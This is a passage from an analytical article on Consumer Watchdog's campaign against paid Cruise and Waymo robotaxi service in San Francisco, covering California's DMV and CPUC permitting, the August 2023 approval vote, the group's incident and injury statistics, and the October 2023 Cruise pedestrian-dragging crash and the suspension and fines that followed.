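# Consumer Watchdog's opposition to Cruise and Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco

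## Consumer Watchdog and California's rules for driverless cars

Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit advocacy group in California, began campaigning over driverless cars in 2012. In August 2023 it urged the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies to carry passengers, not to let Cruise and Waymo run unlimited paid service in San Francisco with robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver. Cruise belonged to General Motors, and Waymo had grown out of Google's self-driving car project. The commission voted three to one to approve both companies. Within eleven weeks the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian.

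The consumer advocate Harvey Rosenfield founded Consumer Watchdog in 1985, and it took its present name in 2008. Its *Request for Finding of Eligibility* (2018), a filing with California's insurance regulator, lists defending insurance policyholders among its chief missions. The group's interest in driverless cars grew out of its interest in Google. John M. Simpson, a former journalist, was its spokesman on the subject through the 2010s. He directed its Privacy Project and led the research for Inside Google, a campaign about the company's dominance and online privacy. By 2023 the spokesman was Justin Kloczko, whom the group described as its tech and privacy advocate.

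Consumer Watchdog works "at the Capitol, in the media, or in the courtroom", according to its *About Us* page. On driverless cars it mostly wrote letters, lobbied legislators, testified at hearings and issued press releases, though it occasionally staged stunts. The Auto Channel's *NHTSA Must Protect Safety, Require Steering Wheel, Driver In Robot Car Guidelines* (2016) reports that Simpson presented a steering wheel to Chris Urmson, the technical head of Google's project, in April 2016. That October the group's executive director, Carmen Balber, brought a roll of toilet paper to a DMV workshop to argue that the draft rules were paper thin.

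### Two agencies, and no vote for cities

A robotaxi company in California needs the DMV's permission to put its cars on the road and the CPUC's permission to carry passengers in them. The DMV's role dates to the California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012). Before then, the state neither prohibited driverless cars nor specifically regulated them. SB 1298 let companies test on public roads if they had $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee and a safety driver at the wheel who could take over immediately. For any other use, a company had to wait until the DMV had written regulations and approved its application.

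The California DMV issued rules for tests with a safety driver in 2014 and rules for driverless cars in April 2018, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915* (2024), a staff analysis of a later bill. A company usually starts with a permit to test with a safety driver. To test without one, it must keep a communication link open to a remote operator, write a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the vehicle, and certify that the car can drive itself. It must also define the car's operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds and conditions in which it is meant to drive. Companies may not charge for rides in test cars, according to the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). To charge, a company needs a deployment permit, which allows it to operate beyond testing.

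The CPUC's permits sit on top of the DMV's. In 2018 the commission set up pilot programs in which companies could carry passengers free of charge, with or without a safety driver, as the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* explains. In November 2020 the CPUC (2020) added two deployment programs, which allow fares. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides goes through these steps:

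1. It obtains a deployment permit from the DMV.
2. It runs at least one representative car on California roads for 30 days after that.
3. It writes a passenger safety plan, covering matters such as how riders find the right car and how staff respond to a hostile person outside it.
4. It sends all this to the CPUC in an advice letter, a written request for approval, which anyone may protest within 20 days.
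5. The commissioners vote on a resolution.

In *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's request, the CPUC limited its review to checking that the application was complete and the safety plan reasonable. It declined to limit Waymo's hours, area or fleet size because the DMV has authority over whether a car can drive safely. The CPUC's rules did not require applicants to have reached any particular level of past performance. The DMV relied heavily on companies' own certifications. According to the Assembly analysis, a company had to "self-certify" that its technology was designed to obey traffic laws to get a deployment permit. The DMV could still suspend the permit of a car it found unsafe, and a DMV suspension automatically suspends the CPUC's permission.

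Cities can only comment during this sequence. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, states in its *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California* (2023) that "Cities do not have permitting authority." San Francisco protested Waymo's advice letter, but CPUC staff ruled that its arguments were policy objections or reopened the commission's 2020 decision, and counted the protest as a comment. When Los Angeles's transportation department asked for local permitting power, the commission replied that state law gives the commission authority over passenger carriers and that it would not delegate that authority. Cities could enforce traffic law and their own ordinances. The DMV's driverless testing rules require companies to notify cities in writing of the roads, hours and number of cars. An earlier draft would have required companies to coordinate their tests with local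 authorities, and the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) records the change.

The state's reporting rules matter a good deal for Consumer Watchdog's later case. A company testing its cars had to report collisions to the DMV, as well as disengagements, when a car left automated mode. A company operating commercially under a deployment permit had to report neither. Companies still reported crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and the CPUC collected quarterly data, but Cruise and Waymo asked it to keep most of that data confidential. A car that stalled in traffic without hitting anything could go unrecorded. According to the Assembly analysis, San Francisco learned of such cases from 911 calls and social media. The DMV has since widened its reporting rules to cover immobilized vehicles, system failures and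 hard braking, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Just before the August 2023 vote both companies held deployment permits from the DMV. The CPUC (2023) set out what each could already do in San Francisco:

| Type of ride | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, with a safety driver | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour |
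| Paid, no driver | Limited areas, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Not allowed |
| Free, no driver | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour |

The companies' operational design domains also differed. Waymo's cars could drive at up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and fog, while Cruise's were limited to 35 and had to stay off the road in extreme weather, according to *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Driverless cars were already legal on every street in San Francisco at every hour, but the companies still lacked the right to charge for those rides across the city and around the clock.

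### From privacy to safety

Consumer Watchdog's first objection to driverless cars was about privacy. In the summer of 2012, after the state Senate unanimously passed SB 1298, Simpson and the group's president, Jamie Court, urged the Speaker of the Assembly in a letter to add privacy protections to the bill or defeat it. They argued that Google would track people on the highway as it already tracked them online. They pointed out that Google's Street View cars had collected emails and passwords from private Wi-Fi networks, and that the Federal Communications Commission had fined the company $25,000 for obstructing its investigation.

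The letter called for a ban on "all data collection by autonomous cars", then made an exception for data the cars need to function. By September, when Consumer Watchdog asked Governor Jerry Brown to veto the bill, its demand was more precise. It wrote that a driverless car should gather only the data it needs to operate and keep it only as long as it needs it, and that any other use should require the consumer's explicit opt-in consent. On data collection, the bill required only that manufacturers tell a car's purchaser in writing what information it collects. Simpson called the bill "completely insufficient" because knowing about the collection gave users no control over it.

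That clause had another gap, which became obvious when robotaxi services later began. It protected purchasers, and robotaxi passengers do not buy the car. The DMV's deployment rules partly filled this gap. *Information Privacy*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires a company either to tell passengers in a driverless car what personal information it collects beyond what safe operation requires and how it will use it, or to anonymize that information. TechFreedom, a Washington policy group, objected in 2017 that California should not write a privacy rule for autonomous vehicles alone.

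In 2012, a motoring article that Consumer Watchdog reposted on its site made a related complaint. It had some sympathy with the group's worry about data but found the campaign too narrowly focused on Google, when other companies would soon build the same cars. This criticism of the group's argument seems right. The Street View affair was a good reason to distrust Google's assurances, but the rule the group wanted made sense for every company, whatever its past.

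Brown signed the bill that September at Google's headquarters, and Consumer Watchdog added safety to its objections the same day. "Substantial safety and liability questions remain," Simpson said in the group's *Google’s Driverless Car Law Poses Threat to Californians’ Safety and Privacy*. The group also complained that the Legislature had not required Google to return for final approval before its cars went from testing to sale. SB 1298 did not require the Legislature's approval at that stage, but it did require the DMV's. For cars with no driver, it also required the DMV to notify the Legislature and to wait at least 180 days after the application before granting approval.

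Consumer Watchdog's emphasis seems to have shifted mainly because of the test data. Companies testing in California had to file disengagement reports explaining when a human took control, and by January 2016 the group had results from seven companies to support its case. It concluded that the cars could not deal reliably with real-life situations, and it strongly endorsed draft DMV regulations that would have required a licensed driver behind a working steering wheel and pedals. In *Google's Own Robot Car "Disengagement" Report Shows Need For Driver Behind Wheel* (2016), the group also called on Google to release videos of the incidents and the technical data from the moments before them.

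The DMV's next proposals no longer required a human driver. Simpson called the new version "too industry friendly" in a news report that Consumer Watchdog reposted. He also objected that the rules relied on federal safety standards for autonomous vehicles that did not exist, which made them "a meaningless house of cards", as Consumer Watchdog told the DMV in April 2017. The group had already pressed for enforceable federal standards to replace the voluntary 15-point safety assessment that NHTSA was asking manufacturers to answer. It wanted binding requirements before deployment, as it had in 2012 over a different hazard, when it argued that protections should be built into a technology while engineers are still designing it.

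On November 7, 2017, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, announced that the company would start running cars without test drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, and would give free rides at first. Arizona required no public reports like California's. Consumer Watchdog demanded that Waymo publish its Arizona driving record before it carried anyone. The group's *Google Must Release Robot Car Safety Record* cited 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles in California during 2016 to argue that the cars were not ready.

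Those figures are weaker evidence than the group claimed. They come to about one disengagement every 5,100 miles, and the rate had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles in a year. The group described each disengagement as a failure of the technology, but the count does not show how many would have ended in a crash with nobody at the wheel. The group also did not name a rate it would accept. Its demand for publication is much stronger, since without an Arizona record nobody outside Waymo could check whether the company's confidence or the group's alarm was justified.

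On October 30, 2018, the California DMV allowed Waymo to test without safety drivers in Santa Clara County, and Consumer Watchdog called the approval premature. In the group's *California DMV’s Approval for Waymo to Test Driverless Robot Cars Is Premature*, Simpson objected that Waymo had only had to certify that it met the requirements, and that the public could not see what it had certified. He wanted the whole application released. He also asked how many miles of controlled testing Waymo had done, whether it would test near schools, and whether each remote monitor would watch one car or a dozen. On the last point, the 2022 text of the DMV's testing rules requires continuous monitoring of the cars but sets no ratio of staff to vehicles.

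The group then obtained a copy of the application through a public records request, but the details of Waymo's insurance were redacted because the company had claimed them as trade secrets. Consumer Watchdog could not tell whether each of the 39 cars was insured for $5 million per accident or whether the company had $5 million in all. The question was reasonable because the regulations require a manufacturer to show that it can pay judgments of $5 million, regardless of how many cars it has. The answer would have mattered to a victim of a serious crash, and it is hard to see how a competitor could have used it.

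The application also included a page of twelve "acknowledgements", in which Waymo affirmed, for example, that its remote operators were properly trained. Simpson compared this to a mother certifying to the DMV that she had taught her son to drive and asking for his license. By then the group was emphasizing safety much more than privacy. It was still using the licensing comparison in August 2023, when Kloczko (2023) told the CPUC that robotaxis "would never pass a driver's license test". By that time he could also cite injury-collision estimates from San Francisco's own departments.

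## The August 2023 vote on paid driverless rides

Consumer Watchdog sent the commission a letter of about 300 words on August 4, 2023, six days before the vote. In it, Kloczko (2023) asked the commissioners to refuse "unlimited expansion" to both companies. He complained that the cars were stopping abruptly, blocking traffic, flashing the wrong turn signals and getting in the way of emergency crews, and that the public was not getting complete information. The group made the same case in press releases the day before the vote and again after it.

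Kloczko's letter makes two arguments that require different evidence. The first is that the new reporting rules, which the commission had begun work on in May, should be in force before anyone voted. For this he had to show only that the commissioners lacked important information and that waiting for it would do less harm than going ahead. But he also wrote that once the commission saw the full picture, "it should understand that robotaxis can't operate on city streets." To support that claim, he needed rates of harm per mile, a fair comparison with human drivers, and some reason to think that limits on hours, area or fleet size would not be enough. The claim also fits badly with his first argument, because if the data were missing, he could not know what they would show.

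San Francisco's departments, which supplied most of Consumer Watchdog's evidence, took a more moderate position than the group and did not oppose paid robotaxis as such. In *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023), the city asked the CPUC to wait for the new reporting rules. Failing that, it wanted the CPUC to approve a limited service and relax the limits as Waymo's data improved.

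### The 240 incidents

Kloczko wrote that San Francisco had reported over 240 incidents since the beginning of the year. The figure almost certainly comes from a table in the city's May 31 filings, which lists 24 incidents in January, 29 in February, 93 in March, 87 in April and 10 in an incomplete count for May. Of these 243 incidents, the table attributes 161 to Cruise and 82 to Waymo.

The number was therefore out of date and too low by August. City officials told the commissioners on August 7 that they had logged almost 600 incidents between June 2022 and June 2023, according to *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023). After the vote, the group raised its figure only to "over 250".

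The city counted reports from the public, its own staff, the press and social media. They covered cars that stopped in traffic lanes, drove erratically, blocked buses or entered construction sites and crime scenes. The city thought it was hearing about only a small minority of these incidents, because most people who encounter a stalled car do not report it. It also had no current mileage to compare with the reports, since the DMV's public figures ended in November 2022. So nobody could tell how much of the jump in March came from worse driving, more driving or more people complaining.

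Kloczko was right that the companies did not have to report these incidents, but only partly right that the resolutions did not mention them. Neither resolution gives the figure of 240, but the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's request, mentions 92 unplanned stops reported in 911 calls between late May and December 2022. Both resolutions also discuss the city's newer reports, but dismiss them as anecdotes that "do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts".

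The group's procedural argument is strongest on this point. The CPUC wanted systematic data, conceded that its own reporting rules might not produce enough, and approved the expansion before changing those rules. It rejected the city's evidence as not systematic enough, a problem the commission itself was best placed to fix.

Fire department staff had filed 18 written reports of robotaxi interference by the end of May and 55 by August 7. In January 2023, a Cruise car drove into a fire scene, and a firefighter could stop it only by banging on the hood and smashing a window, according to *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (2023). In April, a Waymo car blocked a narrow street, and a fire truck on its way to a call had to back up and find another route. On August 5, the day after Kloczko's letter, a Waymo car stopped between a fire engine and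 a burning vehicle, according to *San Francisco's Motion to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023).

Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commissioners that a fire can double in size in one minute. Cruise reported 177 cases in which it had to retrieve a car, which took an average of 14 minutes per case to resolve, and Waymo reported 58 cases with an average of 10 minutes. All this is good evidence for putting conditions on the permits, such as a maximum time for clearing a stuck car, but it does not show that every possible set of conditions would have failed.

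### Two injury collisions and a ratio of 1.3

The group's other number was about injuries. City departments had estimated that Waymo's cars were in injury collisions at 1.3 times the national average for human drivers. The county transportation authority had taken the two injury collisions that Waymo reported to federal regulators for June to November 2022 and divided them by the miles that Waymo reported to the state for the same months. It then compared the result with the national rate of 80 injuries per 100 million miles in 2021. The city did the same for Cruise in a separate filing:

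| | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles, June to November 2022 | 1,922,825 | 789,976 |
| Collisions with injuries | 2 | 4 |
| Collisions with injuries per 100 million miles | 104 | 506 |
| Multiple of the national rate | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 95% range for that multiple | 0.2 to 4.7 | 1.7 to 16 |

The last row, which the city did not calculate, gives the range of true rates that would fit such a small count, assuming injury collisions are random, independent events. Waymo's range is so wide that the 1.3 is close to worthless. One fewer collision would have lowered the multiple to 0.65, making Waymo look safer than the average driver, and one more would have raised it to nearly 2.

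The CPUC rejected the city's analysis partly for this reason. It also objected that a national average mixes city streets with rural roads and highways, and that the city had ignored how the collisions happened. Waymo said that in the first collision, its car was waiting at a red arrow when the car behind hit it and drove off, and that its test driver reported back pain. In the second, nothing touched the Waymo car, but a driver who had swerved around it later claimed to have collided with a pickup truck and blamed Waymo. Both Waymo cars had a safety driver on board.

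The city had anticipated some of this. It counted each collision as a single injury, even where several people might have been hurt, and it probably counted some miles twice, both of which favored the companies. It also pointed out that the companies write their own crash reports, and that NHTSA had found that many self-driving cars hit from behind seemed to have stopped suddenly and unnecessarily. But the city called its analysis preliminary, asked the CPUC to get expert help, and acknowledged that more recent driving might look better. Consumer Watchdog repeated the 1.3 figure without any of those caveats.

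Oddly, the group left out the Cruise figure, which was much stronger evidence. Chance alone does not easily explain a rate six times the average, even with only four collisions. The CPUC's objections weaken this evidence. Three of the four cars had a safety driver, and in one case that driver had taken control before a cyclist hit the car. Without that collision, the rate falls to 4.7 times the average, and the bottom of its range falls to about 1. In one of the remaining three collisions, a Cruise car with no safety driver stopped partway through a left turn and a speeding Toyota Prius hit it. People in both vehicles received medical treatment.

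The CPUC nevertheless concluded that Cruise had "a good safety record". It relied on the five collisions that Cruise had reported under its paid driverless permit, none of which caused injuries. The city replied that Cruise had reported only 87,283 miles under that permit, or about one collision every 17,500 miles. That mileage was far too low to support a finding in Cruise's favor if 1.9 million miles were too few to support one against Waymo.

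The city made a point in its filings similar to Kloczko's line about the driver's license test. It argued that Waymo's violations would keep any teenager from getting a license, and that they all count as one driver's because every car runs the same software. By that reasoning, the miles also count as one driver's. Waymo's six months of driving equal more than 140 years at 13,476 miles a year, the city's figure for an average American, and few people would drive that much with a clean record.

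Behind the comparison was a stronger argument about traffic enforcement. Waymo had told the CPUC that cities could deal with bad driving through ordinary traffic enforcement. The city answered that California law gave police no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation, so the company faced no penalty for offenses that could lose a human driver their license. Cruise seems to have partly conceded this, since its filing mentioned only the power to cite cars for non-moving violations.

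### The recusal demand, Cruise's losses and jobs

Commissioner John Reynolds had been a lawyer at Cruise before he joined the CPUC in 2021. Consumer Watchdog demanded that he recuse himself from the Cruise vote, as he had from a vote involving the company the year before. The group did not name the earlier vote, but it was probably the June 2022 vote on the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), which gave Cruise its first permit for paid driverless rides.

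Reynolds voted on both companies' requests. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that he said at the meeting that he had stayed out of decisions on autonomous vehicles for one year after his appointment and would no longer do so. Kloczko said afterwards that Reynolds "did the bidding of his former corporate employer".

The group cited no rule that required a longer gap, and it did not allege that Reynolds still had money in Cruise. It objected to the appearance of a conflict of interest. Reynolds cast one of the three votes for the approvals on the five-member commission. The commission was asking the public to trust its judgment on thin data, so it had good reason to keep a former Cruise lawyer out of the decision, whether or not it was required to.

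On August 9 the group added a financial argument. Cruise had lost $611 million in the second quarter and over $1 billion in the first half of the year, yet expected $1 billion in revenue by 2025. In Consumer Watchdog's *The California Public Utilities Commission Must Reject Robotaxi Expansion*, Kloczko said this put the company under "tremendous financial pressure to get swift regulatory approval." The losses are relevant to how far the commission could rely on the companies' restraint, though losses do not make a car unsafe and the group gave no such figures for Waymo. The CPUC set no limit on fleet size and wrote that it expected Cruise to be "thoughtful" about how it operated. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was meanwhile telling investors that its fleet of 390 cars would grow several times over within six months.

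Consumer Watchdog raised the jobs argument only after the vote, in *The California Public Utilities Commission Oks Driverless Expansion Despite Incomplete Safety Record*. Kloczko said the commission was speeding up "a massive transfer of wealth away from working people to tech monopolies." The group did not estimate how many drivers would lose work, or when. The CPUC's four goals for its driverless programs were passenger safety, wider access to the technology, better transport options and lower emissions, and did not include employment.

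### The vote

The commissioners met on August 10, after two postponements, and heard more than six hours of public comment. Commission President Alice Reynolds and commissioners Darcie Houck and John Reynolds voted for both resolutions. Genevieve Shiroma voted against them, and Karen Douglas was absent.

The majority read its task narrowly. Under the commission's 2020 decision, an applicant needed a DMV permit, a complete application and a reasonable passenger safety plan, and both companies met these requirements. John Reynolds argued that the cars' safety was a matter for the DMV. According to the CPUC, he also said there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, though he believed they could make roads safer. Houck pointed out that the DMV could still revoke a permit if something went wrong.

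Consumer Watchdog had warned the CPUC the day before not to "pass the buck" to the DMV, because the CPUC had its own authority. The group had a fairly strong legal argument. The state's Passenger Charter-party Carriers' Act directs the CPUC to promote carrier and public safety, and the resolutions affirm that the CPUC may modify, suspend or revoke its permits. The city argued that the DMV's approval of an operational design domain set the outer limits on where and when a company could carry passengers, and that the CPUC could impose stricter ones. The city also cited a case in which the CPUC had withdrawn its approval of a power line in Ventura County, partly because the approval had not dealt with fire risk.

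The majority's best argument against the request for delay was that any new reporting rules would apply to Cruise and Waymo as soon as the commission adopted them, even if it approved the permits first. Until then, however, the fleets could grow without anyone being required to count the stalls.

Houck was right, but that does little to support the majority, because the DMV suspended Cruise's permits that October only after a pedestrian had been badly hurt. Shiroma had objected to this kind of reasoning at the meeting. Consumer Watchdog reported that she said the matter wasn't settled just because nobody had yet been hurt or killed. She thought the vote was premature, and wanted the companies to explain why their cars made unexpected stops and how they would prevent them. Her dissent was much closer to Consumer Watchdog's procedural argument than to its claim that the cars did not belong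 in cities. The commissioners did ask their staff to report back in three months.

Supporters of the approvals far outnumbered opponents in the written record. Waymo's application drew 38 letters of support and Cruise's 39, and each drew one protest and two letters of concern. Chambers of commerce and technology groups wrote in support, as did the American Council of the Blind, the United Spinal Association and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. They argued that driverless cars would prevent crashes and give people who cannot drive a new way to get around. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had made the safety case in a July op-ed, which noted that 37 people had died on San Francisco's streets the year before. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Waymo and Cruise are driven by money not safety* (2023) quoted the op-ed to argue against it.

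Disabled people held differing views. In some of the letters and comments the city later cited, people expressed interest in the cars but worried about the lack of accessibility rules and asked whether the cars could recognize disabled pedestrians. The CPUC did not require Waymo to provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

Supporters claimed more about safety than anyone could know in 2023. The head of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said in its *Waymo, Cruise may now offer 24/7 service throughout the city* that the technology "has proven itself". The same group had urged the CPUC to reject new reporting requirements. Waymo's later record supports their claim much better. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, put Waymo's crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles,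 though the gap in San Francisco was only 35 percent, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

Opponents in city government won a two-month delay and an acknowledgment that their concerns were real (Los Angeles Times, 2023), but neither put any limit on the companies.

### San Francisco's challenge

San Francisco, not Consumer Watchdog, brought the legal challenge. On August 16 the city asked the CPUC to pause both approvals while it prepared a request for a rehearing. The city had to show that it would suffer serious harm without a pause, that it was likely to win in the end, and that the harm to the public outweighed the harm to the companies.

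The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled on three streets in North Beach. Cruise blamed a shortage of wireless bandwidth caused by a music festival more than four miles away, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco's Motion to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (2023). Nicholson gave another reason for a pause in the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023), saying she did not believe the companies had any incentive to keep working on the problems now that they had approval.

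The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the motions were unlikely to succeed. Both companies could already run driverless cars throughout the city without charging fares, so San Francisco would have to explain why fares alone would bring more cars. The city answered that revenue gives a company a reason to expand, and Vogt's remarks to investors supported this, at least for Cruise. But the same fact weakens the case against a pause on fares, since the companies could have kept testing and collecting data during one.

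The CPUC had not granted a pause by September 11, when the city repeated its request and applied for the rehearing. The city argued that the advice letter process had not produced an adequate record of evidence, that the commission had failed in its legal duty to protect the public, and that it should have carried out an environmental review because thousands of robotaxis could add to traffic and delay buses and trains. The commission had already responded to the last point in its resolutions. It considered the environmental effects too speculative to review at that stage and said it needed data from these deployments to judge whether a review was necessary.

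The rehearing request did not undo the approvals either, and the city went to court. *City Of San Francisco Sues CPUC Over August 2023 Robotaxi Expansion Decision* (Symon, 2024) reported in January 2024 on the lawsuit, which sought a review of the commission's decision. Cruise had stopped operating by then, so in practice the case concerned Waymo. Waymo said it was disappointed and would keep serving the city. The suit did not delay Waymo's growth, and the commission approved a later Waymo expansion without waiting for the San Francisco litigation. Los Angeles's transportation department sought a rehearing of that approval, arguing that the commission should have waited, according to a CPUC order on the request.

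## The October 2023 Cruise collision and the permit suspension

Fifty-three days after the commission's vote, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco, then dragged her about 20 feet. The most detailed account comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined what the car had done. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC, with many technical passages blacked out.

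### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan Sentra with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove across the intersection toward a woman who was crossing the far side against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. Police cited both the driver and the woman but considered the driver "most at fault".

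Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's own data. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph, while the Cruise car is traveling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer, at about 19.1 mph |
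| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel problem and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either. The Cruise car gained speed after the Nissan hit her because its software did not predict she would end up in its lane. But Dan Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, quoted a former autonomous-vehicle executive who guessed that most people who saw the first collision would have come to a complete stop.

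The dragging is much harder to excuse. When Cruise's software detected a collision, it used the positions of objects it had been tracking just before the impact to work out which side of the car had been hit, then chose a response. At that moment the car's lidar, which senses objects with lasers, had only the woman's raised leg in view, sticking out toward the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane.

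The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified or tracked them. The car stopped when it did only because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, according to Luu's notes, it could have driven up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

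### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved forward after first stopping. By 6:28 they had a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and more than 100 employees learned of it before the company's first briefing that day. Cruise staff spoke to the mayor's office, NHTSA, the DMV, the CPUC and a group of city agencies but did not bring up the dragging with any of them.

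Cruise planned to play the full video at the meetings and answer any questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and Wood had an explanation ready. But the video kept freezing, nobody asked about the movement, and Wood did not explain it. Cruise sent NHTSA the video that afternoon. The plan worked only with the city's transport, police and fire officials, who saw the video without interruptions. They noticed that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and had Cruise replay the video as many as half a dozen times.

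Cruise's worst dispute was with the California DMV, over the footage it showed the agency at a meeting on October 3. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. A Cruise spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown "the complete video multiple times." The California Highway Patrol, whose staff were also at the meeting, backed the DMV's account.

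Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that connection problems may have hidden the end of it. But a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive, and one Cruise employee at the meeting shared the DMV's recollection. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip, not the full video, but that clip ended before the Cruise car reached the woman, so it does not match the DMV's account either. A full video that froze partway would fit most of what both sides remember.

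Cruise should have described the dragging to the DMV in words, as Quinn Emanuel also concluded. Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, saw the problem right after the meeting and wrote to a colleague that no regulator had "really clued in" to the car's second movement, according to Luu's notes. Nobody at Cruise called the DMV to correct this.

The CPUC heard about the crash by phone. Kong (2023), the commission's lead analyst for driverless cars, swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* that a Cruise manager had said the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, and that the manager had not mentioned the dragging or offered any video. The manager told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered the video and Kong had declined it. Some internal messages support his account, including one from before the dispute began. The CPUC requested the footage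 on October 5 and got it two weeks later, on the day it was due.

By then the dragging was public. On October 6, Forbes quoted Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, as saying that first responders had told him about it (Mission Local, 2023). Cruise declined to comment. Four days later, the DMV asked Cruise for fuller footage. The DMV said it had learned of the second movement from another government agency, which a spokesperson identified as NHTSA, according to Sumagaysay (2023) in *State Pulls Self-Driving Cruise Taxis From Road After Terrifying Oct. 2 Incident*.

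Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although NHTSA's rules require companies to describe what happens after a crash. A paralegal prepared both reports with little supervision from Cruise's lawyers. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, in November, after pressure from General Motors.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. The firm's best evidence is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, which would have been odd if Cruise were hiding it from the DMV. Still, this finding calls for caution. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that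 the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. According to Fortune (2024), the firm also never established what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that night.

### Suspension, fines and closure

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The CPUC also suspended the company's passenger permit, and Waymo kept operating because the DMV's order applied only to Cruise, as KQED reported.

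San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the suspension and again asked the CPUC to reverse its August decision (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Consumer Watchdog appears to have made no public statement about the crash or the suspension in the following months.

Cruise grounded its driverless cars nationwide within days, as Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars and said it had written an update that would have kept the car still on October 2. Vogt resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

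In December 2023 the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for withholding information and for claiming publicly that it had "proactively" shared the full video with the commission. Cruise offered $75,000, and in June 2024 the CPUC approved a settlement of $112,500. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it accepted a $500,000 fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, which went well beyond what Quinn Emanuel had found.

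These fines total about $2.1 million, roughly what Cruise was losing every eight hours in the spring of 2023. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash was therefore not the only reason, but Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits in California.

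### The August arguments after the crash

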